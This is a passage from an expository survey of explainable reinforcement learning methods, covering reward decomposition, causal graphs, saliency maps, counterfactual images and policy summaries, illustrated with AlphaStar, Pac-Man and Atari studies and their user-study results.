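and the method looks for the smallest set $M$ with $\sum_{c \in M}\Delta_c > d$. Destroying more enemy buildings is worth only 40, which is not enough. Adding the enemy units brings the advantage to 65, so these two reasons are sufficient and the explanation can leave out the minerals.

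The method then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both reasons necessary. Without the weaker reason, the advantage would be $65 - 25 = 40$. The extra losses among the agent's own units are a disadvantage of 45, which is enough to outweigh that 40 without any other disadvantage. The short explanation is that the agent attacks to destroy more enemy buildings and units, despite losing more of its own units.

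These numbers describe the agent's future correctly only if every $Q_c$ assumes the same later actions. HRA, an earlier method for dividing rewards, calculates each $Q_c$ as if the agent will always do what is best for that one reward. In a small grid game, Juozapaitis and colleagues found an HRA agent that stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. Walking into the wall did not, and the agent's estimates for that action included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, although it never collected either. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action $b^*$ with the highest total in the next state, then move every $Q_c$ towards $r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s_{t+1}, b^*)$. They prove that this version converges to the correct values when the agent stores its values in a table.

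They consider HRA's explanations misleading because its estimates do not reflect what the agent will earn. The estimates are poor forecasts, but they faithfully explain why the agent walked into the wall, since it chose that action based on the inflated totals.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied reward decomposition to Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The designers wanted safe landings, but they gave the agent small "shaping" rewards along the way, for example for getting closer to the landing pad. The decomposition showed that these shaping rewards determined almost all of the agent's actions, even close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

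People still choose the categories. A designer could move points from one kind of reward to another without changing the total, and the agent's explanations would change while its behaviour stayed the same. *TalkToAgent* (2025) instead has a language model read the reward code and rewrite it to return separate parts, which saves labour but leaves the choice of categories to the language model. AlphaStar's reward for winning has no parts to separate, so its explanation for raising the depots would have a single bar, labelled "winning".

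### What people learn from reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help people who are not AI experts. In its simplified strategy game, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map each turn and could receive six kinds of reward. The 124 participants, 97 of whom had played strategy games for at least ten hours, studied 14 of the agent's decisions, predicting each one before seeing it.

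After each decision, one group saw bars showing the agent's Q-value for every kind of reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game state that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

| Comparison of description scores | Result | $F$ | $p$ |
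|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | Higher with both | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | Higher with bars | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | Somewhat higher with maps | 3.00 | 0.086 |

The statistic $F$ compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and $p$ is the chance of a gap at least this large if the explanations made no difference. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the evidence is good for the bars and weak for saliency maps. Only the group that saw both scored significantly better than the control group.

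The bars also showed that the agent expected large penalties for attacking its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. This was not apparent from its play, in which it seemed never to attack its own side unless it had no alternative. Anderson and colleagues traced this "paranoia" to the training algorithm, SARSA, which learns the value of a policy that still makes random exploratory moves. Some of those moves had hit friendly units, and the estimates still included the resulting penalties after exploration had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars.

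The prediction results were much less encouraging, since no group improved over the 14 decisions. At one decision, 77% of participants were wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack a weak or threatening tank when it would earn more by destroying a fort. Of those who got it right, 68% had seen the bars. At another, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, because the choice depended on the agent's own health and the bars did not show how much that mattered. On three decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

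Shortening an explanation does not necessarily solve this problem. A later user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), compared complete explanations of a policy with explanations of only how it differed from an alternative. People often preferred the complete explanations and never did worse with them, at least when those explanations were of reasonable length.

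### Building predictions into the choice

Reward bars cannot show anything that earns no reward of its own, such as which enemy units will damage a base. A designer could train a separate network to predict such events, but its predictions might not explain the agent's preference, because the agent may not use them. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) point out this problem in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, and therefore make the agent choose based on the predictions.

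The designer first picks a list of features that people understand. For each action, one network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes that action and then follows its own policy. A second network, the combining function $C$, receives only these predictions and turns them into a Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q_F(s,a)$ is the list of predictions. Training the second network leaves the first unchanged, so the predictions learn to match what actually happens and are not bent towards whatever would make the Q-values more accurate.

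If $C$ is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution is easy to calculate. For more complicated functions, Lin and colleagues use a technique called integrated gradients. They move in small steps from the predictions for the rejected action to the predictions for the chosen one, and credit each feature with the change in Q-value it causes along the way.

In an invented example, $C$ multiplies the number of units sent by the share expected to reach the enemy base. A large attack sends 10 units, of which 60% get through, for a Q-value of 6. A small attack sends 4, of which 50% get through, for a Q-value of 2. The technique attributes 3.3 of the difference of 4 to the number of units and 0.7 to the share that gets through.

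Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the contributions add up to the full difference, which is 4 here. This check is useful, but it does not determine how much each feature matters. Changing the number of units first and the share second would give contributions of 3 and 1, which also add up to 4.

They tested the design on Tug of War, a small game built inside StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce units in an upper or a lower lane, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. One agent used 17 features, mainly the damage that each type of unit would do to each base. It won nearly all its matches against the opponent it had trained with, so restricting how it chose actions did not prevent it from learning to play well. In test positions, its predictions were close to what happened when the researchers simulated the rest of the match.

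In one match against an unfamiliar opponent, a large force attacked the agent's lower base. The agent had 1,500 minerals, enough to defend the base, but bought only one building there and lost. It predicted that buying more buildings would protect the lower lane, but it also expected its own units to do a lot of damage in the upper lane later, and this outweighed the threat. The agent was in effect saving money for an attack. Lin and colleagues think it made this mistake because it had never lost in training to an attack on the lower lane.

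This is much closer to a statement of purpose than a bar labelled "winning". If AlphaStar had been built this way, with "enemy units that enter the base" as a feature, we could check how much that prediction contributed to raising the depots. But the designer would have had to choose the feature before training, and the explanation would omit any purpose that no feature describes.

### Splitting expected reward by time

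A Q-value also conceals when rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each or up a path to a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, its Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up. Broken down by time step, they are:

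| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both paths earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins because it gets them sooner.

Towers and colleagues change an agent's network so that it predicts the reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all later rewards. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so these predictions determine what it does. In the Atari game Seaquest, they compared the predictions for firing immediately with those for waiting. The agent predicted a slightly earlier reward for firing, and almost the same rewards after that. It probably expected to fire a moment later anyway, so its choice to fire made little difference in the long run.

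Adding this feature to an existing agent requires training a new agent that learns from the old one. In three Atari games, the new agents scored about as well as the originals or slightly better (for example, 399 against 387 in Breakout). But agents with similar scores may have different expectations, so the explanation strictly applies only to the new agent.

The method also identifies rewards only by their timing, and for AlphaStar it would give a row of zeros followed by the expected result of the match. Ruggeri and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting events as well as rewards. For an event $E$, they estimate the probability that it happens $h$ steps after the agent takes action $a$:

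$$P(E \text{ at step } h \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi).$$

For the depots, this could be the probability that attackers are inside the base one, two or ten steps later if the agent raises the depots, compared with the probability if it leaves them down.

### Predictions that the agent does not use

Such probabilities might be perfectly accurate and still play no part in the agent's choice. Ruggeri and colleagues learn their predictions from what happens after a policy's actions and never feed them to the policy, so they can make predictions for any policy, including one that acts entirely out of habit.

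Belief maps have a similar weakness, since the agent chooses actions using its Q-values, not the map. Deleting the map after training would not change how the agent plays. If the agent stores its values in a table, the map at least breaks down the exact Q-value used to select the action, but this is not guaranteed when separate neural networks learn the map and the Q-values.

In reward decomposition, by contrast, deleting or changing one of the separate Q-values can change which action has the highest total. Deleting or changing the predictions in the designs of Lin and colleagues and of Towers and colleagues can have the same effect. Explanations based on these numbers describe part of what selected the action, even when the predictions are wrong.

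*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to agents that, like AlphaStar, use a value function to guide training but not to choose actions. The method is meant to help designers find out why learning goes wrong. The separate values can help explain why training made an action more likely, but not how the agent chose it during a match.

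Suppose DeepMind had trained an extra network alongside AlphaStar to predict whether attackers would get into the base. The network might have learned, correctly, that attackers usually stay out once the depots are raised. A report based on its predictions would state that AlphaStar raised the depots expecting to keep the attackers out, even if AlphaStar raised them only because the human players it imitated had done so.

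## Asking "why not?": counterfactual questions

Someone who asks why AlphaStar raised its depots usually has an alternative in mind, such as leaving them down. The question is then counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened if the action or the situation had been different. An investigator can use a model of the game to predict where the other action would have led, which can show that the agent's action was a good idea. To find out what the agent's choice depended on, the investigator has to change the situation, run the trained agent again and see whether it still does the same thing.

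### A causal graph of StarCraft II

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers "why?" and "why not?" questions about an agent playing a simplified StarCraft II match. The agent has four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training a marine and attacking. A person first draws a graph of how these actions affect nine quantities, such as the numbers of depots, barracks and friendly units. Each arrow belongs to an action. The arrows for training a marine, for example, lead from depots and barracks to friendly units, because barracks produce marines and depots let a player support a larger army.

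The arrows show which quantities affect which, but not how strongly. The system learns this while the agent trains. It stores each step of play and fits a separate equation for every combination of a quantity and an action that affects it. The equation for the marine is

$$N_{\text{units}} = F_{\text{train marine}}(N_{\text{depots}},\, N_{\text{barracks}}),$$

and only the steps in which the agent trained a marine update it.

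To explain an action, the system follows the arrows until it reaches the quantities that earn a reward. For building a depot, the chain runs from depots to friendly units, then to the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. Long chains would overwhelm the reader, so the explanation includes only the start of the chain and the part next to the reward.

Answering a "why not?" question requires a comparison. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has built a supply depot and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The system compares the actual situation with one in which, according to its model, barracks would have been the better choice.

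| Quantity | Actual situation | Counterfactual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Friendly units | 22 | 22 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs, so the explanation is about depots. A template turns it into a sentence: building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

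It isn't clear how the calculation arrives at three depots. By Madumal and colleagues' definition, the system keeps the current values of whatever comes before the rejected action and uses the equations to predict what comes after it. But the chain for barracks runs from barracks to friendly units to destruction and doesn't include depots. The paper says only that the explanation needs the optimal number of depots at that moment.

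The last two rows are also the same in both columns, so the system has not calculated that a depot leads to more destruction than barracks would. The part of the answer about the goal comes from the arrows a person drew.

### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. Their program compares the value each equation predicts for a quantity with its current value, then picks the action that goes with the largest difference. They justify this by assuming that the agent tries to follow the best possible policy and will therefore take whichever action corrects the situation most.

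With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and between 57% and 84% in five small benchmark games. The StarCraft figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the agent takes its most common action, because a program that always named that action might also do well.

They then tested the explanations on 120 people, split evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent, and those in the groups with explanations could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions about each. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

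| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Statements about which variables an action affects | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The group without explanations did little better than a participant who always answered "I don't know", who would have scored 8. The group with causal explanations predicted correctly 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the group without explanations. Causal explanations did significantly better than no explanations ($p = 0.006$) and than statements about variables ($p = 0.034$). The more detailed version did not do significantly better than either.

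These results show that the explanations help people predict the agent's actions, but not that they describe how it chooses them. An agent that plays sensibly will usually do what the game rewards, so participants could also get better at predicting it by learning how StarCraft II works.

The explanations had no significant effect on trust, which participants rated by how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it is a poor player, a good explanation should not make people trust it more.

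### Why the graph can give the wrong motive

The graph describes what building a depot does in StarCraft II, which is the same whichever agent builds it. All its chains end in the training reward, so every explanation presents that reward as the goal. If an agent pursues something else, the explanation will give the wrong motive even if every arrow and equation is correct. For example, a graph of the CoinRun agent's training levels would connect running right to reaching the coin. The system would then explain that the agent ran right to get the coin, even though the agent ran past the coin when it was moved.

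Likewise, if a graph linked raised depots to a closed entrance and then to winning, an explanation based on it would be that AlphaStar raised the depots to close the entrance and win, even if it acted out of habit.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations model the environment and not the policy, and that the explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it.

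### Adding a copy of the agent's choices

The follow-up replaces the equations with a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to copy the agent's choices. The surrogate is a decision tree, which picks an action by checking a few conditions in turn, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks. To keep explanations short, the tree has no more endpoints than the agent has actions.

The answer to "why not build barracks?" now comes from the tree. In the paper's example, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot because, among other conditions, it has more than two barracks. The program lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just below that threshold, and checks that the tree then picks barracks. The explanation is that the agent already has three barracks and would have built another if it had fewer than two. This describes what the copied policy responds to, and it can be true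 even if building a depot was a bad idea.

The tree also predicts the agent's next action better than the equations did.

| Game | Number of actions | Accuracy of the best equations | Accuracy of the small tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
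| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

But the explanation leaves out any condition in the tree that is not on the hand-drawn chain for the action, on the grounds that such conditions are causally irrelevant. The agent may still respond to these conditions, even though they do not affect what the action achieves. If an agent builds depots whenever its score reaches a certain number, the tree could reveal this strange habit, but the filter would remove it from the explanation. The explanation also still takes the goal from the end of the chain, so it can still give the wrong motive.

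The other addition is a later action that the current one makes possible, which the researchers call the "distal" action. They collected 240 explanations that 30 people had written about a StarCraft II agent, and found that people often mentioned what the agent would do next. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, building barracks enables the agent to train marines, and marines destroy enemy units. A second neural network learns from recorded play which action on the chain is likely to come next, and the explanation includes that action.

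The prediction may be right even if the agent did not take the first action for the sake of the second. A player that copies a human build order, as AlphaStar partly does, will also build barracks before training marines, but it may build them only because they come next in the order.

In a study with 90 participants, people did better with the new explanations than with none in all three scenarios, but clearly better than with the older causal explanations in only one. In that scenario, participants had to help the agent build a series of structures and choose their own next action. They chose correctly 81% of the time with the new explanations, 50% with the older ones and 46% with none. Knowing the agent's likely next step helps a partner, whatever the agent's reason for taking it.

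### Blurring parts of the screen

Methods that rerun the trained agent do not need a drawn graph. One of the simplest of these methods alters small parts of the image the agent receives and records how much the agent's output changes. Together, these measurements make up a saliency map.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring. Let $I$ be the current image, $B$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is strongest at one point on the screen and fades with distance. The altered image is

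$$I' = (1-M)\odot I + M \odot B,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The agent's network gives each action $a$ a raw score $z_a$, which it then converts into a probability. The saliency of the point is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(z_a(I) - z_a(I')\big)^2.$$

Repeating this across the screen produces the map. A similar formula measures how much each part affects the agent's value function. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because covering part of an image with a grey square adds new information, which might make an image classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant.

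The formula squares the change in the scores, which discards its direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AlphaStar's scores are 2 for raising the depots and 1 for leaving them down. If blurring the attackers changes these to 1 and 2, leaving the depots down now has the higher score. If it changes them to 3 and 0, raising them leads by 3 instead of 1. The saliency is 1 in both cases, so the attackers are equally bright on the map.

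Even with the direction restored, the map would not show a purpose. The attackers should be salient whether AlphaStar raises its depots to keep them out or out of habit when attackers appear.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the maps on agents when they already knew what the agents relied on. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen and trained agents to copy an expert agent. The hints encoded the expert's most likely move. Control agents were trained with random hints, so they had to rely on the game itself. The two kinds of agent played alike, but the maps clearly showed that only the first kind relied on the hints.

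They also showed two Breakout agents to 31 students. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. From video alone, 35.5% judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy, and 48.4% chose the agent that relied on hints. After also seeing saliency maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the other.

Other conclusions depended much more on interpretation. An agent that played Pong, a simple form of table tennis, often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. While the agent prepared the shot, its own paddle was salient and the ball was not. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. They had first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

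This may be correct, but the agent also had a memory of earlier images, and the method blurs only the current one. So the agent could have followed the ball closely and still coped with a single blurred view of it. To test the explanation, the researchers could have changed the ball's path and checked whether the agent kept making the same moves.

### Checking what saliency maps suggest

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers carry out such tests. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, rather than just describing where it was "looking". Only three came with further experimental evidence.

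They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games in which an experimenter can change the state of the game directly. If the experimenter moves a wall of bricks, for example, the game redraws the screen, so the agent still sees a proper game image.

Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known explanation of Breakout agents, that they aim at gaps in the wall so the ball can tunnel through, bounce around behind the bricks and score quickly. The tunnel was strongly salient in their agent, which seemed to support this explanation. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere should be salient too. But when they moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the saliency pattern did not follow the tunnel, and it depended heavily on where on the screen the tunnel was.

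This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it does not fully settle whether the agent does. A direct test would record where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel has moved. The agent might, for instance, aim at tunnels on only one side of the screen, in which case "it aims at tunnels" would be a faithful explanation only in some positions.

The next test used Amidar, a game in which the player must cover a set of paths while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues fixed the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All of these changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, and the disordered scores hurt it most. The agent therefore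 depended on the display. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course in every version, so it could not show which changes would matter.

They also found no consistent relationship, over 1,000 frames, between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect. This contradicted their impression that enemies were more salient when close to the player, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies.

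Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. They recommend stating in advance what the agent has learned and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong. One claim in their survey, "The agent mistook the diver for an enemy", does not meet this standard because it is unclear what observation would count against it.

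### Drawing a situation that would change the action

A saliency map shows which part of the screen matters but not what would have to change there for the agent to act differently. A counterfactual explanation can show this with a slightly altered game image in which the agent would choose another action. Suppose Pacman takes a detour to a pill when a ghost is near the direct route. If removing the ghost makes the agent take the direct route, it took the detour because of the ghost, not because it missed the shorter path. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, found that researchers had seldom applied such explanations to reinforcement learning agents.

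Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, made such images with several neural networks. One network compresses a game image and learns to discard anything that would reveal the agent's action. Another redraws the image from this compressed version and the agent's probabilities for each action. Details that depend on the action can then come only from the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.

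To find suitable probabilities, the program starts from $z_0$, a compressed record of the agent's internal activity in the real situation. It searches for a nearby point at which the agent would be likely to take the alternative action $a'$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \Big\{ \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(a' \mid z)\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term keeps $z$ close to the real situation, and the second falls as the alternative action becomes more probable. The action probabilities at $z^*$ go to the drawing network.

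Olson and colleagues tested whether these pictures help people find a fault in an agent. They trained one agent to play Space Invaders normally and another on images that hid its own ship. The two scored about equally well, and the fault was hard to see in their play. Sixty participants watched a video of each agent and said which was faulty. They then studied 20 altered situations and answered again. Half of them saw generated pictures, and the other half saw the most similar real situation, out of 25 million stored frames, in which the agent had taken a different action.

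| | Generated pictures | Similar real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Named the faulty agent after video only | 57% | 63% |
| Named the faulty agent after explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the fault after explanations | 60% | 17% |

The ship never changed position in the pictures generated for the faulty agent, which helped participants work out that the agent could not see the ship. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, such as having an extra alien or missing most of the enemies, and participants could not tell which difference mattered.

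### Do the altered images change the action?

An image can help people even if it is inaccurate. Olson and colleagues' program draws an image that should go with a different action, but its training doesn't require the agent to take that action when given the image. When Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed images from this method back to the agents in *GANterfactual-RL*, the agents chose the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases.

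People had therefore found the faulty agent using pictures that were mostly wrong about what would have changed its action. Huber and colleagues suggest this was possible because the method is good at leaving unchanged anything that doesn't affect the agent's action, such as a ship the agent cannot see. This is enough to reveal a blind spot but not to explain a particular move.

Their own method treats the problem as translation between groups of images. Situations in which Pacman goes left form one group, and situations in which he goes right form another. A network learns to redraw an image from one group so that it fits into the other. A second network, trained at the same time, checks that the result looks like a real game image and belongs to the right group. The first network must also be able to translate the result back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

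These pictures produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. This is much better, and well above chance with five or six actions to choose from, but for some agents more than half of the explanations were still wrong. Anyone who uses such a method to explain an action can run the agent on each picture and discard those that don't produce the intended action.

Huber and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from the pictures what an agent was pursuing. They trained three Pacman agents on different rewards. One earned the most for eating ghosts that had turned blue, another earned points only for power pills, and the third received a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five situations for each agent and picked the object that mattered most to its strategy, scoring one point for each correct answer, up to three.

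| Participants saw | Number of participants | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original situations only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Also pictures from Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Also pictures from Huber and colleagues' method | 23 | 1.65 |

The new pictures did significantly better than the older ones ($p = 0.038$) and than no pictures ($p = 0.001$). However, the researchers excluded participants who had not looked at any of the altered pictures. This rule could not apply to the group that saw no pictures, so the other groups may have been more attentive.

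Despite their better understanding, participants who saw altered pictures were no better than the rest at choosing which agent should play on their behalf, either to score points or to survive. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts than an agent that survives longer, but people often assume that the longest survivor will score most. Participants were no more satisfied with either kind of picture than with none, and some complained about visual errors.

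Huber and colleagues compare their result with two similar studies of other methods. Participants achieved 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps, about 50% with the new pictures, and 60% with reward decomposition. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants, and reward decomposition works only for agents designed for it.

### Why unrealistic situations mislead

A network learns to respond to the images its game produces, but training doesn't determine its response to other images. An altered picture can therefore change the action for reasons that have no role in normal play. For example, researchers can make a network choose a different action by adding noise that no human would notice. This noise changes nothing in the game, so the new action is not evidence of what the agent was responding to in the original situation.

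For this reason, Olson and colleagues warn against judging a picture by how strongly it makes the agent favour the new action. The agent can assign that action a high probability even when people recognise the picture at once as fake. In the game Seaquest, their program once drew two submarines, although the player only ever has one. An explanation based on that picture would describe how the agent would act in a situation that cannot occur in the game.

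Generated pictures sometimes lose small objects, which can also matter. In Space Invaders, the missing object may be a shot that the agent was dodging. Another difficulty is that Huber and colleagues' Pacman agents receive the four latest images so that they can detect movement, but the method generates only one. To check that image's effect, the researchers gave the agent four copies of it, so nothing moved. Some of the failures may come from this lack of movement and not from the picture itself.

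Real game situations avoid these problems, but the study with stored frames shows that they may differ from the original in so many ways that the cause of a change in the agent's action is unclear. Editing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did, offers more control but can also change more than intended. For example, moving the player's character to test whether its position matters also changes its distance from every enemy.

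A realistic change also has to distinguish between the explanations the investigator is comparing. Removing the ghost from Pacman's path has the same flaw as deleting the army that attacks AlphaStar's base, because an agent that merely reacts to the sight of a ghost would change its action too. Moving the ghost to the other side of a wall would be more informative, because it would be close on the screen but many steps from Pacman. If the agent still turned away, that would suggest a reaction to the sight of the ghost, whereas if it took the direct route, the danger would be the better explanation. Such positions come up all the time in Pacman's maze, so the agent would already have seen them.

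### Playing out the rejected action

The investigator can also keep the situation the same and change the action. COViz, a method by Amitai and colleagues, shows the outcome of the agent's action beside that of an action it rejected. Anyone who can save and reload the game can make this comparison by forcing the agent to take the other action and then letting it play on. This requires no graph or generated image, and everything that happens is possible in the game.

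For AlphaStar's depots, the investigator would load the match just before the depots went up and play it out many times, with the depots raised in half of the runs and lowered in the rest. The investigator would have to keep them down for as long as the attack lasts, because if AlphaStar were forced to leave them down for only a single step, it might raise them a moment later and the two sets of matches would hardly differ. The result would then depend partly on how well AlphaStar plays in a position it would not normally get into.

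If the base fell equally often with the depots raised or lowered, raising them would have had no benefit in that match, but AlphaStar might still have done it to keep the attackers out. If the base survived more often with the depots raised, raising them would have been a good action, but AlphaStar might have done it out of habit. The comparison uses the game itself instead of a causal graph's learned equations, so its predictions are more reliable, but it still measures the action's effect rather than the agent's reason for taking it.

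## Summarising a whole policy

An investigator who plays out a rejected action learns about one decision in one match, but some explanations are easier to tell apart over many matches. If AlphaStar raised its depots as readily when attackers were already inside as when they were still outside, habit would explain this better than a plan to keep them out. A policy summary is a short account of how an agent behaves across many situations. It can consist of video clips, rules or a graph.

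### Clips of important moments

Most of what an agent does in a game is routine, and few people will watch hours of it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore show only the moments when the agent's choice matters most. They measure the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

By this measure, a driver's choice between two city streets with similar travel times is unimportant, but leaving a motorway at the right exit is important because missing it causes a long delay.

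In their experiment, the program ran an agent through 50 games and kept five moments, replacing the least important whenever a more important one came up. Each clip lasted 40 steps, so viewers also saw what led up to the moment and what followed.

The most important moments in a game often resemble each other, so five clips might all show the same kind of chase. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. The example below uses invented numbers for a Pac-Man agent and a two-clip summary.

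| Order | Moment | Highest Q-value | Lowest Q-value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty corridor | 310 | 300 | 10 |
| 2 | Ghost close behind | 280 | 60 | 220 |
| 3 | Power pellet within reach | 400 | 310 | 90 |
| 4 | Ghost close behind again | 290 | 50 | 240 |

Both versions start with the first two moments, then replace the corridor with the power pellet, which has a larger gap. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces the corridor because it is the more similar of the two clips to the pellet, as neither the corridor nor the pellet moment has a ghost. At the fourth moment, the basic version drops the pellet, its least important clip, and ends up with two almost identical chases. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two chases and replaces the old one with the new one, so the pellet stays in the summary.

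Amir and Amir tested the summaries by asking people to choose which of several Pac-Man agents of differing skill should play on their behalf. Participants were significantly more likely to pick the better agent after seeing HIGHLIGHTS clips than after seeing random clips or the beginning of the agent's play, and they rated the HIGHLIGHTS clips as more helpful. The diversity rule improved their choices further.

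This is good evidence that the clips help people judge how well an agent plays, but people can judge that without knowing what the agent is trying to do. In Huber and colleagues' study of altered Pac-Man images, participants improved at understanding the agents' goals but not at choosing between the agents.

### What the Q-values leave out

The gap depends on the agent's worst option, even if no sensible player would consider it. Suppose Pac-Man can escape a ghost equally well by going left or up, but would die by turning back. The gap is large, so the summary includes this moment, even though the agent's only real choice, between left and up, made no difference. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the number of possible actions. AlphaStar has so many that at least one is probably disastrous in almost any situation, so the gap would hardly distinguish important moments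 from routine ones. AlphaStar also has no Q-values from which to calculate the gap.

Errors in the Q-values affect which clips are chosen. If an agent doesn't recognise a danger, its Q-values for a safe and a dangerous action will be close together, and the summary will probably omit the moment when it takes the dangerous one. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had value estimates that barely changed when a coin was present. If a Q-learning agent's values were as insensitive to the coin, the summary method would rank the moment when it passes the coin as unimportant, though a viewer would learn most about the agent's goal from that clip.

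Even with a well-chosen clip, the viewer has to infer the agent's motive. A clip of the depot game would show only what the player on the forum saw. Five more clips would help only if they included cases where the attackers were still outside, and HIGHLIGHTS does not select clips for that purpose.

### Other ways to choose clips

An investigator can record more than Q-values while an agent plays. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) score every step of a match on several measures, each meant to pick out moments a human supervisor would want to look at.

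| Measure | What it is based on | A moment it would pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The value function's estimate for the current state | The agent is close to winning |
| Confidence | How unevenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions | The agent has no clear favourite |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the value estimate is rising or falling | The agent's prospects suddenly get worse |
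| Incongruity | The gap between the value the agent expected and what followed | Something unexpected happens |
| Riskiness | The gap between good and bad actions | A mistake would be costly |

Confidence is $1 - 2J$, where $J$ measures how evenly the probability is spread across the options, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for a uniform choice. If an agent had only two options, raising the depots or leaving them down, and gave each a probability of 0.5, its confidence would be −1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a confidence of 0.06, and 0.99 and 0.01 would give 0.84.

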